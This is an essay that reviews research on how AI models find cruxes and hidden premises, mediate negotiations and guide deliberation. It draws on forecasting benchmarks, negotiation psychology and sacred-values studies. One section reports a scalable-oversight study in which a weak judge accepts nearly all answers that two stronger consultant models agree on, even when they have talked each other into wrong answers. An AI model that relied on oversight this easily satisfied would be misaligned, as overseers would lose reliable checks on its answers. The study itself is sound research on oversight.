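Suppose there is a 50% chance that a town will require school uniforms next year, and one school is trying them out. The crux is whether that school will report less bullying by June, and there is a 25% chance that it will. The chance that the town will require uniforms rises to 80% if it does and falls to 40% if it doesn't. (These numbers are consistent, because a quarter of 80% plus three quarters of 40% is 50%.) The uncertainty about the town's decision is 1 bit now, 0.722 bits after a yes and 0.971 bits after a no. The expected uncertainty after the trial is 0.25 × 0.722 + 0.75 × 0.971, or about 0.909 bits, so the crux is worth the expected drop of about 0.091 bits.

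In real life only one answer arrives, so nobody sees what the price would have done after the other one. Dai and colleagues deal with this by scoring how far the price moved. If the probability goes from *p* to *p*′, the score is

*p*′ log₂ (*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂ ((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)).

This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the uniforms example, it is 0.278 bits after a yes and 0.029 after a no. Weighting these by 25% and 75% gives 0.091 again. So the average score over many cruxes estimates their average value of information, although any single crux's score depends on which answer came up.

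The fall in entropy would also give the right average, but in individual cases it can be negative even when people have learned a lot. If a scandal cuts a candidate's chance of winning from 90% to 50%, entropy rises, so the fall is −0.531 bits, while the divergence is 0.737 bits.

### Which models ask useful questions

CruxBench contains 293 Polymarket questions. For each question, eight models read up to ten news articles and proposed one crux that would be answered within a window of at most thirty days. They couldn't search the web. Another model then looked up the answer and the time it became known, and agreed with human checkers 92.6% of the time. The researchers compared the average market price in the 24 hours before that time with the average in the 24 hours after. A crux that the model couldn't resolve scored zero.

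Prices move whether or not a crux is answered, so a model needs to beat a baseline in which the crux's answer arrives at a random hour in the window. This baseline scored 0.007 bits. At the high end, picking the moment of greatest movement with hindsight scored 0.129 bits.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.016 bits, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.014 and GPT-5.4 at 0.013. The other five models scored between 0.009 and 0.012, which was not reliably better than random timing. For an event that starts at 50%, the random baseline is equivalent to a price change of about five percentage points, Opus's score to about seven, and the hindsight score to about 21. No model could reach the hindsight score, because some of the largest movements come from surprises or noise.

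Even when two models found the right issue, small differences in wording could change their scores a lot. One market asked whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of December. Claude Opus asked whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. When French authorities announced two arrests, the market's estimate rose from about 24% to 43%, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already taken the arrests into account, so DeepSeek's crux scored only 0.002 bits.

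This is partly a weakness of the scoring. About 64% of the cruxes resolved to no because the event hadn't happened by the deadline. Traders can see a deadline approaching, so their estimates may shift gradually over several weeks, and comparing one day with the next will miss most of that shift. The scoring also credits a crux with any shift caused by unrelated news that arrives at the same time.

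Still, the better-scoring questions tended to be more useful. The researchers gave three other models the answers to the cruxes and had them forecast the original events. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities. Lower is better, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. The answers to Claude Opus's cruxes improved the score from 0.198 to 0.176, a modest gain considering that those answers contained information about the future.

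The scores correlated strongly (0.90) with general capability, as measured by an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Models*, which uses that index, ranks eight models released from April 2026 onwards above the best one from March. These newer models would probably find better cruxes, but there don't seem to be any published CruxBench scores for them yet. The existing questions may not be a fair test for them, because they could have learned the outcomes in training.

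It is hard to guess how much better newer models would be. The correlation comes from only eight models, and their scores span just 0.007 bits from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, a range that covers several years of progress. Scale Labs' HiL-Bench tests newer models on a related skill, which is noticing that they are missing information and asking for it. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3. But noticing a gap in instructions is probably easier than predicting which future event will change people's minds.

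### Letting two models change sides

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a crux to work through together. They were looking for ways that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A well-known proposal is debate, in which two models defend opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. However, the more persuasive model may win even when it is wrong.

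Their alternative borrows from double crux. Two models, called consultants, start with different answers to a multiple-choice question. In each round, each consultant reads the other's reasoning, lists the points where they conflict, notes which argument is stronger on each, and then keeps or changes its answer. They stop when they agree or after five rounds. A weaker model then reads the result and gives the final answer.

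The researchers used 620 questions from three very hard tests, choosing ones that exactly one of the two consultants had initially answered correctly. The consultant pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
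|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Judge after a debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Judge with two separate explanations | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better consultant's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by about 13 points on average, but most of the gain came from GLM and Kimi. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judges did slightly better when they read separate explanations from two consultants who never talked to each other. The average was also below what someone would get by accepting the better consultant's first answer.

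That last comparison is a little unfair because it assumes someone already knows which consultant is better. On a subset in which each consultant started out right about half the time, judges got 59% right after disagreement resolution and 42% after debate, averaged over the twelve combinations of judge, pair and test. So the discussion helped beyond letting the weaker consultant defer to the stronger one.

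It is less clear whether finding cruxes helped. Consultants in a debate had to keep defending their first answer, while those in disagreement resolution could change their minds. That freedom might explain much of the difference. Consultants were also told to list every concrete conflict, and nobody checked whether the conflicts they listed were the ones their answers depended on. It would be useful to test consultants who can change their minds but don't list any conflicts.

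### How often they agreed on the wrong answer

The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, but they often agreed on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. In each trap, one consultant had started with the right answer and the other persuaded it to switch.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often the consultants agreed on a wrong answer. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the judge answered 149 of 367 questions incorrectly. The consultants failed to agree on only two questions, and the judge overruled an agreed answer only twice, so the consultants must have agreed on a wrong answer between 145 and 151 times, or in about 40% of cases. With GLM and Kimi as consultants, the judge answered 80 of 252 questions incorrectly and never overruled an agreed answer. The consultants failed to agree on ten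 questions, so they must have agreed on a wrong answer between 70 and 80 times, or in 28% to 32% of cases.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the tests, GPT-4o and Claude agreed on a wrong answer about six times out of ten. When the two models settled a disagreement on that exam, their agreement was a reason to think the answer was wrong.

The judge accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers, so it was almost no protection. The consultants' stated confidence wouldn't have helped much either. They rated it as low, medium or high, which the researchers treated as 25%, 50% and 75% and scored by squared error. A "high" rating therefore scores 0.0625 when the consultant is right and 0.5625 when it is wrong. GLM-4.6 scored about 0.07 when it was right and 0.54 when it was wrong, so it must have rated its confidence "high" nearly every time in both cases. Jiang and colleagues attribute the successful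 agreements to better-calibrated confidence, but GLM-4.6's scores are what one would expect if its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right.

Telling a consultant not to agree too easily didn't solve the problem. The researchers tried this on one test, with GPT-4o and Claude, and accuracy stayed between 67% and 68%. The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones may be harder to talk out of a correct answer. Anyone who uses a model to settle a disagreement should still measure how often the agreements are correct, not only how often they occur.

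### A dispute between scientists

In the one study here in which people used a model to settle their own dispute, they used it only for the preparation. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026) brought together two camps of researchers who had disagreed in print. People shown a display of faces tend to overestimate the percentage that belong to a minority. The camps disagreed about whether viewers overestimate even more when the group is also a minority in the viewers' own community.

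The team used language models to extract and organize the two camps' claims, which helped them identify the central disagreements and draft experiments. The researchers refined these drafts into two preregistered experiments that varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities. People overestimated more when the faces belonged to a local minority. After both camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses moved closer together.

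This collaboration went better than the one on AI risk, probably largely because the scientists could run an experiment on the point they disagreed about. Nobody can do that for whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the models' contribution is unknown. They suggest that a model can make collaboration easier to start and that the parties may see the model as impartial, which would be valuable even if its list of disagreements were no better than a person's.

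Other researchers want to automate more of the process. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) describes a system for deciding between rival theories when the specific models and experiments have to be discovered along the way.

### Disputed facts and shared premises

All of these tests are about disputed facts, and most of the disputes are between language models. A method that looks for differences will miss a hidden premise that both sides share. Suppose a model writes nine arguments about school uniforms, some for and some against, and all nine judge the policy only by its effect on bullying. Comparing them in pairs would raise questions about bullying rates and the quality of the studies, but it would not reveal the assumption that only bullying matters. A program could instead look for what the arguments have in common, but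 most of the similarities would be trivial, and some would exist only because the same model wrote all nine.

CruxBench can only score questions that some event will settle within a month, and no event will settle whether schools should judge a uniform policy solely by its effect on bullying. The market also gives a single estimate for everyone who trades on it. A crux could move that estimate a lot while leaving two camps as far apart as before, if both changed their minds by the same amount in the same direction.

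*AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) studied whether people who already hold strong views judge controversial factual claims better with debates between AI systems than with advice from a single AI that argues for the right answer only half the time. But researchers can also check whether those claims are true. Jiang and colleagues could count their agreement traps only because they had the correct answers. If two parents agreed on a mistaken premise about uniforms, researchers would have no correct answer to compare it with.

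## Looking for the interests beneath opposed positions

In a negotiation experiment, researchers can tell when both sides share a mistaken premise because they know what each side wants and can compare that with what the other side thinks. The best-documented mistake is assuming that whatever helps one side must hurt the other.

### Positions and interests

Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on management and politics, gave a now standard example in a 1925 lecture. In a small room in a Harvard library, another reader wanted the window open and Follett wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room instead, which gave the other reader more air and kept the north wind off Follett. That was all either of them wanted, whereas a compromise that left the first window half open would have made the room both stuffy and draughty.

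Positions are the parties' demands, such as "open the window" and "shut the window." Interests are the needs or concerns behind those demands, in this case fresh air and shelter from the wind. Because only the positions contradict each other, the readers had a dispute only as long as both assumed that no other window was worth discussing.

Roger Fisher and William Ury built their 1981 handbook, *Getting to Yes*, around the distinction between interests and positions. They advise negotiators to handle personal friction separately from the problem, to ask why the other side wants what it demands, and to invent several options before choosing one. They recommend settling any remaining conflict by a standard that neither side controls, such as a market price. People also ask "why?" when looking for a crux, but a crux is a belief while an interest is a need, so the two sides can discover compatible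 interests without either having been wrong about the facts.

### Giving way on different issues

Interests often do conflict, but the parties may still gain by trading. Suppose the two parents who disagree about school uniforms sit on a committee that must decide how often children wear a uniform and whether families or the school will pay for it. Each parent divides 100 points between the two issues. The parent in favour puts 80 on having uniforms every day and 20 on sparing the school's budget. The parent against puts 30 on having no uniforms and 70 on sparing families the expense. A parent who gets half of what they want on an issue gets half the points they put on it.

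| Settlement | Parent in favour | Parent against |
|---|---|---|
| Uniforms every other day, cost shared equally | 50 | 50 |
| Uniforms every day, school pays | 80 | 70 |
| No uniforms, families pay | 20 | 30 |

Both parents do better if each gives way on the issue they care less about than if they split the difference on both. If one parent puts *a* of their 100 points on the first issue and the other puts *b* on it, giving the first issue to the first parent and the second issue to the other yields *a* + (100 − *b*) points in total. Splitting both issues yields 100, so the trade gains *a* − *b*, which here is 50. If both parents had put 80 points on the same issue, every settlement would have totalled 100, and one parent could have gained points only if the other lost them.

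In *To Err is Human*, Drake (1995) describes a classic experiment by Dean Pruitt and Steven Lewis that works the same way. A buyer and a seller had to agree on prices for iron, sulphur and coal. Iron offered more profit to the buyer and coal to the seller, so they did best when the seller gave way on the price of iron and the buyer gave way on the price of coal.

### The fixed-pie assumption

Negotiators have to suspect that such a trade exists to find it, but many assume that the two sides' interests are directly opposed and that they are dividing a fixed pie. In *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, Bazerman (2003) quotes the American congressman Floyd Spence on SALT, the Cold War arms-control talks with the Soviet Union. Spence reasoned that the Russians would accept a treaty only if it was in their interest, and that if it was, "it can't be in our best interest". A Soviet official could have used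 the same premise to reject any treaty the Americans would sign.

In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) tested how common this assumption is. By Drake's account, 180 people played the buyer or the seller of a car and negotiated the financing, delivery date, colour and tax, with five options for each. Financing and delivery were worth more to one side, and colour and tax to the other. At the start, after five minutes and at the end, the negotiators estimated how much the other side would earn from each option. Someone who assumed a fixed pie would expect the other side's payoffs to be their own in reverse. For example, a seller whose financing options paid from nothing up to $4,000 would guess that the same options paid the buyer from $4,000 down to nothing, in the same steps.

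Most people began with this assumption (nearly all, according to Drake). Many then corrected it, usually within the first few minutes, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. The correction may not have caused the higher earnings, since better negotiators may both learn faster and bargain better. In a companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie also found the assumption in rating scales and in the comments of negotiators thinking aloud, so it doesn't seem to be only a product of the payoff tables.

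How people answer depends on what they are asked to estimate. People who have just made a deal often guess that the other side earned about as much as they did, even if they see negotiation in general as a contest over a fixed amount.

Negotiators sometimes miss an outcome that they both want. Bazerman describes a simulation by Leigh Thompson with eight issues, on two of which the parties had identical preferences. On at least one of those two, 39% of pairs failed to reach the outcome that both preferred. Even in the pairs that succeeded, negotiators often thought they had beaten the other side. Similarly, employees might want more training to make their jobs secure, while managers want the same training to make the staff more flexible. If the employees assume that managers will resist, both sides may settle for less training than either wanted.

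Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, call this the lose-lose effect and review 32 experiments that document it. They note that people sometimes accept the worse outcome even after realizing their interests are compatible, so pointing out a shared interest may not be enough. Thompson and Hastie also found that this error was unrelated to the fixed-pie error, so a mediator who corrects one can't count on having corrected the other.

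The fixed-pie assumption comes close to meeting all four conditions for a shared hidden premise. Negotiators rarely state it, a reasonable person could deny it, and both sides need it to get from "they want this" to "we should resist it". The evidence that both sides accept it is less direct, because the researchers mostly inferred it from numerical guesses. But executives who had missed a trade in one of Bazerman's simulations said afterwards that they hadn't known trades were possible.

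The experiments can't show how often the assumption is wrong outside the laboratory, because the researchers built a trade into each task. Bazerman argues that only a small percentage of negotiations are purely about dividing a fixed amount, since most involve delivery, timing and relationships as well as price. That seems right for business contracts, but it is less obviously true of a referendum with two options.

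### Why the assumption lasts

People who think their interests are opposed have little reason to ask about the other side's priorities, because they think they already know them. In the research Drake reviews, negotiators spent less than 10% of their time exchanging information, and telling them that the other side's priorities might differ didn't make them exchange more. However, joint outcomes improved even when only one of the two negotiators offered or sought information, so one curious party, or possibly one curious mediator, may be enough.

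*"Fixed pie" a la mode* (1995) distinguishes between negotiators who reason well but lack information and those who have the right information but misread it. A mediator could help the first group by telling them what the other side wants. The second group might hear the same message and still see a fixed pie, in which one side can gain only if the other loses.

People also distrust offers because of who makes them. In a 1990 study by Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger, which Bazerman reports, interviewers asked Americans to judge an arms-reduction proposal. When the interviewer attributed it to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it strongly favoured the Soviet Union and 28% thought it favoured both sides equally. When the interviewer implied that it came from Ronald Reagan, the figures were 27% and 45%. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*,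 describe how this traps negotiators, who reach an impasse if they make no concessions but find that the other side devalues any they do make. A mediator's proposal might avoid this problem, provided both sides think the mediator is neutral.

### Inferring priorities from what people say

An AI mediator is a language model that helps people who disagree understand one another or reach a joint statement. Some ask people questions before a group discussion, and others draft political statements for a divided group. A mediator looking for a trade has to work out what each side cares about most, which the parties may not say plainly.

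*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) proposes using a language model to convert each message into signals about what the speaker values. A statistical model then combines those signals with the speaker's offers to update the probabilities of several hypotheses about the speaker's priorities.

In a simplified version of the updating, a mediator thinks it equally likely that a parent puts 70% of the weight on cost and 30% on the uniform itself, or the reverse. The method uses the psychologist Duncan Luce's rule that the chance of picking something is proportional to its weight. If the parent brings up cost, which has a 70% chance under the first hypothesis and a 30% chance under the second, the probability of the first rises from 50% to 70%. If the parent brings up cost again, it rises to about 84%. The calculation would give misleading results for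 a parent who complained about cost only as a bargaining tactic, which is a good reason to include offers as well as words.

A mediator could also ask for better evidence. Bazerman recommends making three different offers at once, all equally good for the person making them. Even if the other side rejects all three, the one it dislikes least shows which issues matter to it.

Knowing the other side's priorities doesn't guarantee a good deal. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave language models their partner's preferences before they bargained over several issues. The models described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but the informed side did not reliably do better. The models often conceded what the partner wanted without getting something they valued in return, and the final agreements depended heavily on the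 opening offers. These models were bargaining for themselves, which is somewhat different from a mediator's job of proposing both halves of a trade.

### A dispute over a basketball jersey

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested AI mediation with 164 people. Each person played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer, played by GPT-4o, who believed the seller had sent the wrong basketball jersey for a sick nephew. The two had posted bad reviews of each other and had to negotiate a refund, the removal of both reviews, and any apologies. In some disputes GPT-5 mediated, and a smaller model decided when it should step in. Others had a human mediator, recruited online and without professional training, and the rest had no mediator.

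The sellers divided 100 points among the issues, and a bonus encouraged them to pursue what they said they valued. The buyer put 57 points on the refund and 14 on keeping its own bad review up. The average seller put about 39 points on refusing the refund and 30 on getting that review removed. An obvious trade was therefore for the seller to give the refund and the buyer to remove the review.

The AI mediator suggested a trade at 38% of the points where it could have spoken, compared with 7% for the human mediators. One human mediator told the parties that both would have to make some compromises, while the AI offered specific packages, such as a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid the postage, with both sides posting neutral reviews.

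It is less clear that these suggestions produced better deals. Hale and Gratch measured how much room each dispute had for a trade by how differently the two sides had divided their points. (They used one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, which would be about 0.39 for the parents on the school committee.) Where there was more room, the parties' combined points were higher with an AI mediator than with a human one, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). Walking away counted as zero points, so the combined points reflect both how good the deals were and how often people made one.

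About 47% of the disputes with an AI mediator ended with somebody walking away, compared with 54% without a mediator and 58% with a human one. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The human mediators may not have helped at all, so they may be easy to outperform, and the AI has not yet been compared with trained professionals on this task.

The average negativity score of the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI stepped in. It did not change significantly with human mediators or at comparable moments in disputes without a mediator. However, another language model scored the emotions, and its ratings agreed moderately with people's for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all for sadness and fear.

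The main limitation for finding hidden interests is that both kinds of mediator could see how the parties had divided their points, so the experiment tests whether a mediator can use priorities but not whether it can discover them. Discovering them may be harder than it sounds, because when the sellers stated their priorities again after the dispute, the new rankings had an average correlation of only 0.58 with the old ones.

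Hale and Gratch also summarize earlier work on the same kind of dispute, in which outside raters preferred a model's mediation messages to those of novice mediators, and human mediators got better outcomes when they happened to act as the model would have advised. But *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025), which compared human and model responses to heated online arguments, found that the models wrote much longer and less readable messages and asked fewer questions. Asking fewer questions is a bad sign for this purpose, since a mediator who doesn't have the parties' priorities in a table will have to ask about them.

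### Points of disagreement for a judge

*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts what the parties to a legal dispute agree and disagree about. The system helps a judge decide the case, so it looks for the stronger party rather than a trade between the parties. The researchers used 104 car-insurance disputes from India and 351 disputes over ownership of internet domain names.

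Three language models each summarize a case under fixed headings, including the facts both sides accept, the points they dispute, their demands and their arguments. One of the models then merges the three summaries. In one case, both sides agreed that a vehicle's owner bought it on 29 November 2002 and insured it on 19 December. The owner said it was stolen on 23 December, but the insurer said it was stolen on 18 December, in a different place.

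The summary correctly lists the date and place of the theft as disputed, but it wrongly puts the insurer's claim about 18 December under the facts that both parties agree on. It also doesn't state that the policy covers only thefts that happen after it begins, which is the premise that makes the date important to both sides. That premise is true and probably too obvious to help a judge, but a search for shared premises would have to find it.

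Pawar and colleagues had no reference summaries, so they compared the agreed facts and disagreements with sentences that another program had labelled as facts or issues. Word overlap, measured as an F1 score, was 0.35 for insurance and 0.30 for domain names. These scores are a weak measure of accuracy, since a good summary can use different words and the labels may be wrong. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) has a better reference, because it compares a simulated mediator's points of contention with those marked by people, but it also relies partly on similar wording.

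*DRAssist* did somewhat better at predicting the winner. Its best F1 score, averaged over the two parties, was 0.78 for insurance disputes and 0.62 for domain names, compared with 0.53 and 0.46 for random guessing. In the domain-name cases, the models tended to pick the complainant, and even the best version identified only 31% of the cases that the other party won. The models were small and are now old, so current ones would probably score higher.

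Even with better models, this task would differ from mediation. *DRAssist* labels each demand "accepted" or "rejected" without identifying why a party made it. The researchers also removed insurance cases without a clear winner, and those may be where a mediator could have helped most. But a mediator can do harm where a judge is needed. If the theft happened on 23 December and the policy covers it, the owner is entitled to the money. Proposing that the owner accept half in return for quick payment treats a right as a preference to bargain over. Fisher and Ury's advice to use objective criteria offers some protection, but only if somebody applies the criteria before proposing the trade.

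### Values that people refuse to trade

The main objection to this approach is that some conflicts are about things people won't trade. Psychologists call a value sacred, whether or not it is religious, when a person refuses to trade it for any material benefit. Offering such a person a trade can make the conflict worse.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. They classed people as moral absolutists if they rejected any compromise on an issue no matter how much their people would benefit. 46% of the settlers were absolutists about giving up land, and 54% of the students were absolutists about Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return. The other participants also opposed compromise, but not regardless of the benefit.

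Each person read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment, the basic version had Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem in exchange for a state. In the second, Israel would also pay every Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. In the third, Israel would instead formally declare that it was giving up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

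The money made the deal more acceptable to people who weren't absolutists, as a negotiator would expect, but it made absolutists more outraged and more supportive of violent opposition. The same thing happened in other experiments that offered a life of peace and prosperity instead of money, so the problem wasn't only that cash seemed insulting.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They roughly halved the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds that absolutist settlers would strongly support a violent response by about three quarters. In the parents' trade, a concession is worth whatever the other side gains from it. But the researchers designed these symbolic concessions to add no material benefit, and participants didn't become more confident that the deal would work. The concessions seemed to matter because the adversary had given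 up something sacred too.

One reply is that many such values are only "pseudosacred". Ginges and colleagues report this view from earlier laboratory research, in which people call a value absolute but will compromise once they stand to lose enough by holding on to it. The experiments count against applying this to everyone, because offering absolutists a larger benefit made them more hostile. They don't refute it, since the deals were hypothetical and participants lost nothing by refusing. Someone may also call a demand sacred to get better terms, and a survey answer alone isn't enough to tell whether they are doing so.

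Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, agree that differences over sacred values make disputes much harder to resolve, but argue that reframing the issues can help to overcome the barriers. Two interviews from 2006, quoted by Ginges and colleagues, suggest how that might begin, because each speaker wanted a statement from the other side before any bargaining. Ghazi Hamad, a spokesman for the Hamas-led government, said that Israel should first apologize for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948, and then the two sides could talk about negotiating the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognized its right to exist as a Jewish state.

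A defender of Fisher and Ury could call this an interest in recognition, which a mediator might uncover by asking why. That is a fair extension of the idea, but it gives up the assumption that enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another. If a mediator holds that assumption, it is a hidden premise that the parties may reject.

This matters in practice for a model that suggests trades as readily as GPT-5 did in the jersey dispute. Before proposing a trade, the model could ask each side the question that identified the absolutists, which is whether any benefit to their people would make a compromise on the issue acceptable. If a side says no, the model should hold back the offer of money and ask that side what the other would have to acknowledge first.

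## AI that questions the parties and supports their discussion

A model can also ask people for their premises instead of inferring them from text. It can ask for their reasons and what would change their minds, then restate their answers and invite them to correct anything it got wrong. But a badly worded question can suggest a premise that they didn't already hold.

### How a question can plant a premise

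Suppose a chatbot interviews the parent who favours school uniforms. It asks why, and the parent says that uniforms reduce bullying. It then asks what the parent would think if a good study found no effect on bullying. "I'd probably still want them," says the parent, "because mornings are a nightmare." The chatbot sums up the parent's view as wanting uniforms either for less bullying or for easier mornings, and asks what it got wrong. The parent replies that easier mornings wouldn't be enough if the uniforms cost a lot.

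The parent has now rejected the assumption that only bullying matters, and has brought up cost, which the original argument left out.

But suppose the chatbot's second question had been "So you think schools should judge uniforms by their effect on bullying?" The parent would very likely say yes, because the premise sounds sensible and resembles what they just said. If the other parent also said yes, the transcript would seem to contain a shared hidden premise, even though the chatbot supplied it and the first parent would have rejected it after a moment's thought about mornings. "What evidence about bullying would change your mind?" is less obviously leading, but it still assumes that the answer has to do with bullying.

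People agree rather easily with a chatbot's account of what they said. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,800 Americans. For some of them, a chatbot sorted their answers into categories and asked whether it had chosen correctly. When people explained their view of the economy, 96% of those asked confirmed the category the chatbot chose for their reason, but human coders who read a sample of the answers agreed with only 67% of its choices. Across all the questions, respondents confirmed 92% to 96% of the chatbot's choices, while the coders agreed with 61% to 91%.

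Coding errors may explain some of this gap, since respondents know best what they meant. But respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders used it for 10% to 40% of answers, so it seems more likely that respondents accepted poor categories out of politeness or haste. A current model would probably categorize answers better than this chatbot, a version of GPT-3, but people may be just as ready to agree with it. A correction, like the parent's remark about cost, is therefore better evidence than a yes.

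Open follow-up questions worked better. When the chatbot asked people to say more, their answers became more specific and more often included reasons, though the average interview took six minutes instead of three. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compared AI interviewers with trained human ones in text chats and found no detectable difference in how specific the answers were. The AI interviewers also collected more material per minute, so it should be feasible to question many people on each side of a dispute.

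A chatbot that argues while it interviews people may well change the views it is meant to record. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 16 of the 27 people who talked to a chatbot that always opposed them changed their opinion, compared with 9 of the 29 who talked to a balanced one, though these groups are small.

### Asking people what they assume

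There doesn't seem to be a published trial in which a model asks both sides for their cruxes. The closest is *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, October 2026), an experiment in which a chatbot helped people examine their own assumptions before a group discussion. It had 1,173 participants in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

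Everyone first read a short neutral briefing. Some then talked for seven minutes with a chatbot running on Google's Gemma 4, some spent the same time alone writing responses to the questions that guided the chatbot conversations, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Finally, everyone discussed the policy by text for ten minutes with two people who had prepared in the same way. Most groups included both a supporter and an opponent of the policy.

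The researchers instructed the chatbot to help people do three things: state their view and the main consideration behind it, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and understand how an opponent might reason. It could ask once for the basis of a view but was not to keep asking why. To reveal assumptions, it could ask how the policy would work in practice, including the steps in between. It could raise one competing consideration but not a series of objections, since that might make people defensive. It was also told not to praise or criticize anyone's position or try to make it less extreme. Its replies were two or three sentences long, and it spent the last couple of minutes summarizing the person's view.

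These are good instructions for finding hidden premises, with one exception. The chatbot could "gently draw attention to assumptions underlying" a person's reasoning, which requires it to guess those assumptions instead of asking about them.

### Better discussions

Li and colleagues measured the quality of the discussions with a version of the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed in 2003. A message earns points when its writer engages with what others said, justifies demands, appeals to the common good or tries to build consensus. It also earns points for respect towards affected groups, other people's proposals and counterarguments. A language model scored each relevant message, and the researchers averaged the totals within each group.

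Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than groups that had watched the video (*d* = 0.31) and groups that had written alone (*d* = 0.27). The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. An effect of 0.31 means about 62% of the chatbot groups would score above the median video group. In groups whose members disagreed at the start, the effects were 0.38 compared with the video and 0.30 compared with writing alone. Groups without opposing views showed no detectable benefit, but there were only 88 of them, too few to rule out a similar effect.

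Gemma 4 was both the chatbot and the judge, so it may have given higher scores to the style of argument it had encouraged. A second Google model gave the groups similar scores, with a correlation of 0.88. People also rated 108 messages, and their total scores had a correlation of 0.70 with Gemma's. That is reasonable agreement overall, but the correlation was only 0.05 on respect for affected groups.

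Justification is the part of the index most relevant to hidden premises. A message gets no points for a bare demand, one for a reason without a complete link to the demand, two for a complete link, and three for two complete links. To get two points, the parent who favours uniforms might have to explain why less bullying is a good enough reason to require them, which comes close to stating the hidden premise. Justification scores were higher after the chatbot than after writing alone (*d* = 0.27). They were also higher than after the video (*d* = 0.22), but that difference was not statistically significant.

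The chatbot may have led people to state more of their premises, but the index doesn't measure whether anyone else in the group accepts them. Two opponents could each get full marks for links that the other rejects.

### Understanding the other side

Just before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot said they understood their opponents' reasons better than people in the other two conditions did, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. They also reported more empathy for opponents than people who had written alone, but not significantly more than people who had watched the video. After the discussion, the difference in understanding was no longer statistically significant, but chatbot users still reported more empathy than those who had written alone.

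These are participants' ratings of their own understanding. Nobody asked them to state an opponent's reasons and had an opponent check their answers, as in an ideological Turing test. Feeling that the other side makes sense could help people look for a shared premise, but they could still be wrong about what the other side assumes.

During the seven minutes, 30% of people using the chatbot changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those writing alone and 17% of those watching the video. By the end, though, the average change was about the same size in each condition, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on the seven-point scale, and its direction didn't differ either. The chatbot seems to have brought forward changes that discussion would have produced anyway.

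Opinions within groups also moved closer together during the discussion. The gap between the two most distant members shrank by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. The researchers tested each decrease against zero rather than against the others, so the ranking is only suggestive. People can move closer for different reasons, without sharing a premise.

One of the published conversations shows how easily a careful chatbot can contribute a premise. A participant supported the Medicaid work requirement on the principle that people who want government assistance should contribute to society. Later the participant remarked that health is "the greatest progenitor of wealth". The chatbot then asked how the principle fitted with the idea that health "can be a prerequisite for work". The participant found this somewhat circular and wondered how anyone could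 work without health. The thought was useful, and in the discussion the participant said that the policy might unfairly hurt people too ill to work. But the chatbot had introduced the link between health and work, after the participant had linked health to wealth. An analyst who read only the participant's later messages would probably attribute the premise to the participant alone.

The same participant told the group, "We can also agree that the logic seems to be sound", and blamed the difficulty on implementation. A search for shared premises is meant to produce statements like this, though here it is one person's opinion of what three people think.

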